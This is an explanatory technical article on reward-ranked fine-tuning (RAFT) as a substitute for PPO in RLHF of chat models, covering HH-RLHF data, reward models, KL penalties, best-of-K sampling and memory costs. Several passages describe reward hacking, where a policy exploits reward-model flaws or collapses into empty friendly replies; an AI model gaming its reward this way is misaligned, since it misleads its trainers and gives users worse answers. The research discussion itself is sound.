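# Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) as a simpler substitute for PPO in training open chat models

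## How chat models were trained on human preferences in early 2023

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) trains a chat model on its own best answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a second model scores them, and further training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *RAFT* as a replacement for proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training chat models on human preferences.

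A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. Pre-training on a large amount of text makes it good at continuing documents, which is different from answering questions. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that a pre-trained model may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions.

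In early 2023, developers usually trained chat models on human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They followed the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The method has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, training a reward model on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

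### The HH-RLHF comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. A group that cannot do this needs comparisons collected by someone else. Dong and colleagues took theirs from HH-RLHF, the "helpful and harmless" data that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

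Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and saw two replies at every turn. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. On the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply is the preferred answer for training. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for red-teaming. The version of the dataset that Dong and colleagues used has 112,000 training pairs.

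In one entry, a user wants their girlfriend to cook more. The assistant asks whether the user has reminded her how nice the food tastes, and the user admits they could do better. The "chosen" answer suggests telling her how much the user enjoys and appreciates her cooking, and mentioning the work behind a good meal, such as finding ingredients and cleaning the kitchen. The "rejected" answer is a vague question: "Have you considered making an effort to create more harmonious interactions?"

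Most people would probably agree with the label here, but the labels overall are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The red-teaming data also contain few really good responses to harmful requests, because the workers kept steering those conversations toward the worse reply. Some early models that Bai and colleagues trained recommended therapy to any user who expressed even slight displeasure.

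### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the work of pre-training on a smaller and better set of texts, each consisting of a prompt and a good answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the given answer, token by token. OpenAI's contractors wrote answers for this stage, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Dong and colleagues made do with the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, which are themselves the output of language models, and ran LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, through them once.

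They published their models' responses to the cooking prompt at each stage. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B produced "Would you like to try the recipe?", which did not answer the prompt. After SFT, it suggested bargaining with the girlfriend by offering her something she really wanted.

The same loss yields a common measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity, in the definition that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give, is the exponential of the average loss per token:

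$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. SFT lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity on held-out chosen answers from 4.78 to 3.78. Researchers track perplexity during later training because a model trained to maximize reward tends to lose fluency. It is an indirect check because it measures how well the model predicts text written by others, and a model could do that well while writing poor answers of its own.

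### The reward model

SFT trains a model to imitate the answers it is given, but good answers are expensive to write. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, so the second stage uses such comparisons to train a scoring function, called the reward model. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$.

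The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choices people actually made:

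$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

For the cooking prompt, a reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, and to 0.05 if the gap is three points.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the cooking prompt, and to no other scores, would not change it. The comparisons therefore do not determine how a score for the cooking prompt relates to a score for a question about tax. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but one shift for the whole dataset cannot correct offsets that differ between prompts. Dong and colleagues call comparison across prompts "meaningless". That may be slightly too strong, since a single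 network scores all prompts and its offsets are unlikely to be random. But nothing in the training ensures that the offsets are correct, which matters for any method that ranks answers by reward.

Reward models also make plain mistakes. The one that Dong and colleagues used in their main experiments matched the human label on about 75% of held-out pairs. An Anthropic reward model scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of the US presidential election much higher than an admission of ignorance.

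### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the third stage, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs no human labels, only prompts, and OpenAI used about 31,000 of them.

A policy can engage in reward hacking, gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores were similar for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's quirks.

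The standard safeguard is a penalty on distance from the SFT model, of which the trainer keeps a frozen copy as a reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In practice the trainer deducts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from the reward of each answer. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the deduction is about 0.3 points.

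Researchers disagree about how much this penalty matters. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call it crucial because text loses coherence without it. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Dong and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 in their PPO runs. Reward models differ in scale, so a good value for one project is a poor guide for another.

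### PPO and its four models

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for general reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When used to train a chat model, PPO treats each token as an action and needs four models: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and a critic. The critic, which can be a separate model or an extra output on the policy, predicts from a partial answer how much reward is still to come.

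One round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the reference supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The score arrives only at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token.
3. The critic's predictions turn these rewards into an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each token, an estimate of how much better things went than expected.
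4. The policy takes several small steps that make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The critic learns from its errors at the same time.

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.8 for the cooking prompt and the policy's answer receives 1.5. The answer's tokens will then mostly have positive advantages, and the policy will shift toward similar answers. After many such rounds, Dong and colleagues' PPO-trained model suggested new recipes for the girlfriend to try, and added that she might be nervous in the kitchen and appreciate being shown some simple dishes.

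Large steps can wreck a policy, so PPO limits them by clipping. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. That older policy dates from the start of the round and is not the frozen reference. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

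With PPO's clipping parameter $\epsilon$ at its usual value of 0.2, raising a good token's probability in each round improves the objective only until it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and lowering a bad token's probability only until it reaches 0.8 times. On seven simulated-robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

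PPO uses clipping to limit how much each update changes the model. A chat model may not need this protection, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it a far better starting point than a randomly initialized robot controller has. When Ahmadian and colleagues turned clipping off in RLHF, learning hardly changed, and with it on, clipping had taken effect less than 5% of the time. Some of PPO's complexity was perhaps never necessary for chat models, but it was part of the standard method in early 2023.

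The obstacles for a small group were memory and tuning. PPO typically keeps all four models in memory together and trains two of them, the policy and the critic, which takes far more memory than running them. A common way to save memory is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Instead of changing all 16.8 million numbers in a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, LoRA can train about 131,000 numbers in two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. For GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trained parameters and a third of the GPU memory. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO without LoRA, so they used it throughout their PPO baseline.

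Tuning was the harder problem to solve with money. PPO's results depend on the learning rate, the clipping range, the KL coefficient, the settings of the advantage estimate, the number of steps per batch, and code details such as how rewards are rescaled. Ahmadian and colleagues write that this takes "niche expertise". Even Anthropic had to cut some runs short when they became unstable. It also found small models harder to stabilize than large ones, which put groups that could afford only small models at a disadvantage.

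### Picking the best of K answers

Best-of-K sampling was already a way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning. It draws K answers from the SFT model, scores them all, and shows the user the one with the highest reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to study reward models, with K as high as 2,048. At equal average reward, human raters judged best-of-K summaries to be about as good as those from PPO, and PPO had drifted further from the starting model. Best-of-K uses only the order of the scores, so their scale makes no difference.

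The method owes its reputation to a comparison in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time, and combining the two methods improved little on best-of-64 alone.

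The comparison favored best-of-64, which spent 64 times as much computation on generating each answer. A browsing model with 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge them with hindsight. Nakano and colleagues also note that their reward model had learned mainly from the output of imitation-trained and best-of-K models, which may have made the reward model easier for PPO to exploit. But best-of-K performed better without any tuning of a training algorithm.

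The drawback of best-of-n sampling is that it requires extra computation for every question. A service that runs best-of-64 generates and scores 64 answers each time a user asks something. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem while collecting HH-RLHF, where some of the replies were the best of 16. Crowdworkers complained that those models were slow, and Anthropic raised the workers' pay. RAFT does the sampling during training instead. In repeated rounds, it fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers so that it learns to give answers of that quality at the first attempt.

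### Names

Other methods share RAFT's abbreviation or some of its vocabulary. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, also called RAFT, trains a model to answer questions from documents fetched by a search system and does not rank answers by reward. "Rejection sampling" also has two meanings. *WebGPT* uses it for choosing the best of K answers at inference time, whereas Patel uses it for fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Patel's usage is short for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes reward-ranked fine-tuning. *BrowserAgent* (2025), on training web-browsing agents, cites the RAFT paper for this general technique. The abbreviation RFT can mean either rejection-sampling fine-tuning or reinforcement fine-tuning, which updates a model with the kind of reinforcement learning algorithm that reward-ranked fine-tuning was designed to avoid.

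## 2023: the algorithm and its two ways of ranking answers

Dong and colleagues changed the central rule of RAFT during 2023. In the April version, the main algorithm compared answers to different prompts and trained the model on the highest-scoring ones in the batch. The final version, from December, compared only answers to the same prompt. The rest of the loop stayed much the same, but the change affects which prompts the model learns from.

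### Ranking across prompts

In April 2023, a round of RAFT had four steps:

1. The current model writes one answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the answers.
3. The trainer sorts the whole batch by score and keeps the top $1/k$ of it.
4. SFT on the kept prompts and answers produces the model for the next round.

In experiments on film reviews and everyday dialogue, Dong and colleagues used batches of 1,280 and kept a fifth of each, or 256 examples. They trained the model on these examples four times before drawing the next batch.

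An offline variant uses a fixed collection of prompts and answers instead of generating new answers. It puts $k$ random pairs into a pool, then works through the collection in batches. Whenever an answer scores higher than the lowest-scoring one in the pool, it replaces it. The model trains on the pool after each batch. Given enough batches, the pool will hold the $k$ highest-scoring answers in the collection, whichever prompts they belong to. The final paper argues against relying on such a collection, because learning from fixed data works well only if the data cover the answers that an excellent model would give, and there are far too many possible answers for that.

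Ranking across prompts is easiest to defend when a score means the same thing for every prompt. The film-review task comes close. The model had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, which means much the same thing for any film. But some openings make a high score easier to reach. One calls a film "absolutely HORRENDOUS", while another is full of praise for a low-budget crocodile movie. Continuations of the crocodile review will probably reach the top fifth far more often, so the model would train mostly on reviews that were already positive.

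### Ranking per prompt

The final version draws several answers to each prompt:

1. The current model writes K answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores all of them.
3. For each prompt, the trainer keeps the answer with the highest score.
4. SFT on these answers produces the model for the next round. The rounds continue until the reward levels off.

Dong and colleagues took their prompts from HH-RLHF and discarded those longer than 256 tokens, which left 82,147. They used 2,048 of these, about 2.5%, in each round. With K at 32, the model writes 65,536 answers in a round and trains twice on the 2,048 that are kept.

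In an early run of this kind, with K set to 8, the model learned to answer the cooking prompt at some length. It suggested complimenting the girlfriend on her cooking, helping her in the kitchen and planning a menu together.

An appendix to an earlier version of the paper describes ranking per prompt as the original form of RAFT, modeled on best-of-K sampling. Dong and colleagues then switched to ranking across the whole batch because it "tends to be more efficient". They returned to ranking per prompt for HH-RLHF because the reward model there was trained only on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which do not make scores comparable across prompts. The final paper uses only per-prompt ranking.

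### An example with invented scores

Suppose a model has written three answers to each of four prompts, and the trainer can keep four in total. The April version drew only one answer per prompt, but the two ranking rules are easier to compare on the same twelve answers.

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a thank-you note to a neighbor | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
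| Get my girlfriend to cook more | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Work out the tax on an inherited house | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| What dose of this painkiller is dangerous? | −0.4 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |

Ranking across prompts keeps all three thank-you notes and the best cooking answer. It keeps no answers to the tax question, which is hard, or the painkiller question, which is sensitive. The model trains on even its worst thank-you note, because that note scores higher than every tax answer. If these scores are typical, the same thing will happen in every round, and the model's behaviour on tax and medicine will change only as a side effect of training on other subjects.

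Ranking per prompt keeps one answer from each row. The kept answers have an average score of 1.70, compared with 3.05 when ranking across prompts. But the model can learn from the difference between a kept answer and the model's usual answer to the same prompt, which averages 0.65 points when ranking per prompt and 0.15 when ranking across prompts. A trainer who compared only the average scores of the kept answers would therefore choose the wrong rule here.

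If every score in the painkiller row were 10 points higher, which the reward model's training does not rule out, ranking across prompts would keep all three painkiller answers, including the worst, and one thank-you note. Ranking per prompt would keep the same four answers as before.

A drawback of ranking per prompt is that it always keeps an answer, even when all of them are bad. If all three painkiller answers are dangerous, the model trains on the least dangerous one as though it were good. This could realistically happen with the red-teaming prompts in HH-RLHF. A larger K makes it more likely that at least one answer is acceptable, while a minimum score would help only if scores were comparable across prompts.

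There is also something to the claim that ranking across prompts is more efficient. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution. The top fifth of a large batch then lies on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of five answers lies only 1.16 above it. Both rules generate five answers for each one they keep. If every prompt had the same average score, ranking across prompts would therefore find better answers for the same money. The advantage shrinks as prompts differ more, because the ranking increasingly selects easy prompts instead of good answers. With a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$ among answers to one prompt and $\sigma_b$ among the prompts' averages, the kept answers beat their own prompts' averages by

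$$1.40\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}}$$

compared with $1.16\,\sigma_w$ for ranking per prompt. The two are equal when $\sigma_b$ is about two-thirds of $\sigma_w$. In a chat dataset that mixes thank-you notes with questions about overdoses, the prompts probably differ by more than that.

### The objective and the gain from more samples

RAFT aims at the highest average reward over the prompts $x$ in a dataset $D$:

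$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y)$$

If the policy $\pi$ could represent any distribution, the optimal policy would give probability 1 to the highest-reward answer for each prompt. This is another reason to rank answers per prompt, since the best answer to one prompt does not depend on other prompts.

RAFT cannot search all possible answers, so it approximates the best answer with the best of K samples and repeats the search with a better model in each round. The incomplete search is useful, because a policy that reached the maximum reward would always give the same answer to a given prompt and would exploit every flaw in the reward model.

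A larger K gives the model better answers to learn from, but the returns diminish. For rewards that lie between 0 and $B$, Dong and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{j\le K} r(x,y_j)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,r(x,y)+\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{2}\log K}$$

so the gain over a single answer grows at most as the square root of $\log K$. The bound is too loose to help in choosing K. At K = 8 the square root already comes to 1.02 times $B$, which is more than the whole range of the reward, and Dong and colleagues tested no smaller value.

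If the scores for one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of K answers scores on average $1.42\sigma$ above the mean for K = 8, $1.77\sigma$ for K = 16 and $2.07\sigma$ for K = 32. Each doubling of the number of answers sampled adds roughly $0.3\sigma$.

### What happens when rewards change scale

Ranking per prompt uses only the order of the scores. For any positive number $a$ and any shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt,

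$$\arg\max_j\, r(x,y_j)=\arg\max_j\,\big(a\,r(x,y_j)+c(x)\big)$$

This covers the 10 points added to the painkiller row. A trainer can also switch to a reward model with a scale ten times as wide without retuning anything, whereas the scale of the reward matters a great deal in PPO. Ranking across prompts tolerates a change of scale or a shift that applies to every prompt, but not a shift that differs between prompts.

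RAFT can also include the KL penalty. The trainer then ranks the answers by an adjusted reward,

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty lowers the score of an answer from 2.0 to 1.7 if the answer has become 20 times as likely as under the SFT model. It then ranks below an answer that scores 1.8 and is as likely as before. The penalty can change which answer the trainer keeps, but it doesn't affect the SFT step that follows.

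The adjustment makes the ranking less robust to changes in the reward model's scale. Shifts that depend only on the prompt still cancel out, but if the scale becomes ten times as wide and $\beta$ stays the same, the penalty has only a tenth of its former weight. A trainer who uses the penalty once again has to tune $\beta$ for each reward model.

### RAFT as a policy gradient

RAFT looks like a way around reinforcement learning, but its update closely resembles that of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) sets out the objectives of both. REINFORCE maximizes the expected reward of sampled answers, and its gradient is

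$$\nabla J_{\mathrm{REINFORCE}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

RAFT maximizes the log-probability of the best sampled answer $y^*$. For one prompt with K answers, its gradient is

$$\nabla J_{\mathrm{RAFT}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\,y_j=y^*\,]\;\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes an answer more likely, and the factor in front of it determines how far the model moves. That factor is the reward in REINFORCE, while in RAFT it is 1 for the kept answer and 0 for every rejected one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats methods like RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE in which the reward is either 1 or 0.

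The three cooking answers scored 2.9, 2.3 and 1.7. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline first, such as the average score, which gives weights of 0.6, 0 and −0.6. The model then moves toward the best answer and away from the worst. With RAFT, the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The worst answer becomes less likely only because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1, and the model gets no direct signal about what was wrong with that answer.

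*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT as training only on positively rewarded samples. This description fits mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong, better than it fits chat, where RAFT can train on an answer with a negative score. The best painkiller answer, for example, scores −0.4 and still receives the full weight of 1.

An answer that ranks first by 0.01 points also counts as much as one that ranks first by 3. When all K answers are about equally good, chance largely determines which one ranks first, and training on it makes the model more certain but doesn't improve it.

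The match with REINFORCE is exact only for the first step after sampling. RAFT then keeps training on the same answers, which came from a slightly older version of the model. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t$, but the 2023 versions of RAFT do not.

### Filtering as KL-regularized optimization

Even without the KL penalty, a single round of RAFT has a built-in limit on how far the model can move. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that filtering samples by reward solves a KL-regularized problem with a reshaped reward. Their experiments cover image, layout and molecule generators, but the result holds for any generative model, and they note that specialized forms of it were already known for language models.

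For RAFT the argument is short. Let $\pi_t$ be the model that writes the answers in round $t$, and let $F$ be the share of its answers to the same prompt that score lower than $y$. The answer $y$ wins if the other K − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability $F^{K-1}$. If there are no ties, the winning answers therefore follow the distribution

$$p(y\mid x)=K\,F^{K-1}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

With K = 8, a median answer becomes a sixteenth as likely as before. An answer that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and no answer can become more than 8 times as likely.

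The general problem of maximizing $\mathbb{E}\,\hat r-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t)$ has a known solution, in which $p$ is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{\hat r/\alpha}$. The two distributions agree if

$$\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\alpha}=(K-1)\log F$$

So best-of-K filtering produces the ideal solution to an RLHF problem, with two differences from the usual one. The reward $\hat r$ depends on an answer's rank among the model's answers instead of on its score, and K does the work of the KL coefficient. (Anil and colleagues print K in place of K − 1 for this case, but their general formula gives K − 1.)

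Because RAFT uses ranks, a nonsensical answer that the reward model scores at 50 gets no more weight than if it had narrowly come first. This limits reward hacking but doesn't prevent it, since the answer still comes first whenever the chat model writes it.

Filtering can also solve the usual RLHF problem, with the original reward, if the trainer instead accepts each answer with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\alpha}$, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward. Anil and colleagues point out that this wastes most of the samples. With a limit of 5 and $\alpha=0.5$, an answer that scores 2 has about a 1 in 400 chance of being accepted. Best-of-K always accepts one answer in K, so the number of samples it needs is predictable.

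The April version ranks answers across prompts, so its filter selects pairs of a prompt and an answer. When the trainer keeps the top fifth of a large batch, the pairs above the cutoff become five times as common in the training data as they were in the batch, and all others disappear. The filtering therefore changes the mix of prompts as well as the answers, although the objective treats that mix as fixed.

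The built-in limit applies to one round at a time, because it measures distance from the latest model rather than from the SFT model. If SFT reproduced the filtered distribution perfectly, choosing the best of 8 answers from a model that already writes best-of-8 answers would amount to choosing the best of 64 from the original SFT model. Three rounds would amount to the best of 512, and $T$ rounds to the best of $K^T$. The KL divergence from the SFT model would grow without bound, by about $\log K$ per round, or 2.1 for K = 8.

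Real training is much less effective than that, because the model gets one answer to each of a few thousand prompts and has to generalize to the rest. But the calculation shows why a trainer might want the explicit penalty, or at least a rule for when to stop.

### Tests of K, temperature and the KL penalty

Dong and colleagues varied three settings, starting each time from the same SFT model. One setting is the sampling temperature $\lambda$, which controls how varied the answers are. A temperature below 1 favors the most likely tokens. The last column of the table shows diversity, measured as the number of different word pairs in the model's answers divided by the total number of word pairs.

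| K | Temperature | KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.180 | 3.953 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.251 | 3.953 | 0.239 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.329 | 3.953 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.198 | 3.921 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.263 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 0.264 |
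| 8 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 0.260 |

Using K = 8 samples raises the reward by 1.41 points, and increasing K to 32 adds only another 0.15. Dong and colleagues recommend the largest K that a project's computing power allows, but a group with limited computing power would lose only a little reward by staying at 8.

Temperature had little effect on the final reward. Before any RAFT training, the best of 8 answers scored 3.41 on average at a temperature of 0.7 and only 2.48 at 1.0, but after training, the models' rewards were within 0.06 points of each other. Dong and colleagues suggest that models generalize better when trained on more varied samples, since the model trained at 0.7 scored much lower on new prompts than on its training prompts. Higher temperatures also left the model with a more varied vocabulary. They warn that the SFT model may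 start to produce random symbols above 1.0, and advise inspecting the first batch of kept answers and using the highest temperature that still gives sensible text.

RAFT seems to have only partly taught the model to give best-of-K answers at the first attempt. At a temperature of 1.0, the best of 8 answers from the SFT model, where training started, scored 2.48, while the model after all rounds of training scored 2.14. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different prompts and sampling settings.

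The KL penalty kept the model closer to the SFT model but lowered its reward by up to 0.11 points. It did not improve perplexity or diversity. Dong and colleagues conclude that the penalty is optional, for projects that have a reason to limit the KL divergence. They report one number for each setting, with no measure of spread, so differences of a few hundredths could be noise. The reward in the table also comes from the reward model used to choose the training answers, so these tests cannot show whether the penalty prevents reward hacking.

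### Answers from other models, and RRHF

A model trained with RAFT can learn from another model's answers. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and weaker open model, on answers that LLaMA-7B had produced during a RAFT run. GPT-Neo's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it learned from its own best answers. A group that needs models of several sizes could therefore sample from the largest and use the same answers to train them all.

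Learning from many sources is central to RRHF, a similar method that appeared in the same month as RAFT. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collect several answers to each prompt from any mixture of the model itself, other models and people. Like RAFT, the method includes SFT on the answer with the highest reward. It adds a ranking loss that also makes use of the rejected answers. Let $p_i$ be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to answer $i$, and $r_i$ the answer's reward. The ranking loss is

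$$L_{\mathrm{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)$$

If the worse of two answers has an average log-probability of −1.2 and the better one −1.5, the loss is 0.3. Training lowers the worse answer's log-probability and raises the better one's until their order matches the rewards, at which point the loss for that pair is zero.

Yuan and colleagues regard the ranking loss as necessary and present it as an advantage over RAFT. When they removed it, the average reward on the HH-RLHF data fell from −1.03 to −1.14. (These rewards come from a different reward model, so they are not comparable with the numbers above.) The test only partly supports their claim, because it used answers collected before training, while RAFT's main idea is to draw new ones as the model improves. In their own experiments, drawing new answers after each full round of training raised the reward from −1.02 to −0.96 and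 then to −0.94, roughly the same gain as from the ranking loss.

The RRHF paper also describes its method as a "best-of-*n* learner", because the trained model's average reward came close to that of the best answers in its training data. This was true in the first round, when the model averaged −1.02 and the best answers −0.95. By the third round, the best answers had reached −0.65 and the model only −0.94, so the model improved more slowly than the answers it was learning from, as in RAFT.

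The most worrying result came from refreshing the answers more often, every 32 training steps. The reward jumped to 0.34, and the model began to give friendly but empty replies, thanking the user and saying it was glad to help. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the reward to −0.86 and restored sensible text.

At 64 prompts per step, 32 steps use 2,048 prompts, the same number as a RAFT round, but Dong and colleagues saw no such collapse without a penalty. The ranking loss may partly explain the difference, since it pushes the model away from rejected answers as well as toward good ones. Yuan and colleagues' reward model was also weaker, agreeing with the human label on 68% of pairs, compared with 75% for Dong and colleagues'. The perplexity figures aren't comparable. Yuan and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-2, to measure how natural the generated replies were, and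 perplexity rose from about 15 to 64. Dong and colleagues' figure does not cover the model's own replies. Their diversity measures are better evidence that RAFT avoided this failure, since a model that kept thanking its users would have used less varied wording.

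## Memory, running time and stability: the claims against PPO

Dong and colleagues recommend RAFT over PPO mainly because, they argue, it takes less memory and time, has fewer settings to tune and behaves more predictably. Their evidence comes from a PPO baseline that they ran in TRL, an open library from Hugging Face, on eight A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. TRL has its own ways of saving memory, so some of their measurements reflect the 2023 version of that software more than PPO itself.

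### Memory when every weight is trained

The jobs in a round of RAFT can run one after another. The policy generates all the answers, and the trainer stores them as text. The trainer then unloads the policy, loads the reward model and scores the stored answers. Finally, it unloads the reward model and runs SFT on the best answers. Only text and scores pass from one job to the next, so the GPUs never have to hold more than one model. The optional KL penalty adds only a separate pass of the reference model over the stored answers.

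RAFT therefore needs as much memory as its most demanding job, which is SFT. The usual optimizer, Adam, stores several numbers for each parameter in addition to the parameter itself. *ZeRO* (2019) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter when most of the computation uses 16-bit numbers, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that count. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it gives the following:

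| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's estimate of their variance | 4 | 28 GB |
| All | 16 | 112 GB |

A model that only writes or scores text needs just its weights, or 14 GB. PPO trains two of its four models. If each of the four has 7 billion parameters, the total is

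$$112+112+14+14=252\ \text{GB}$$

which is 2.25 times as much as RAFT needs. Both figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that a model stores while it processes text. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, put PPO's requirement at more than three times that of SFT. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* has a rougher rule of 10 bytes per parameter, which leaves out the gradients and the precise copy. That gives 70 GB for RAFT and 168 GB for PPO, so the ratio hardly changes.

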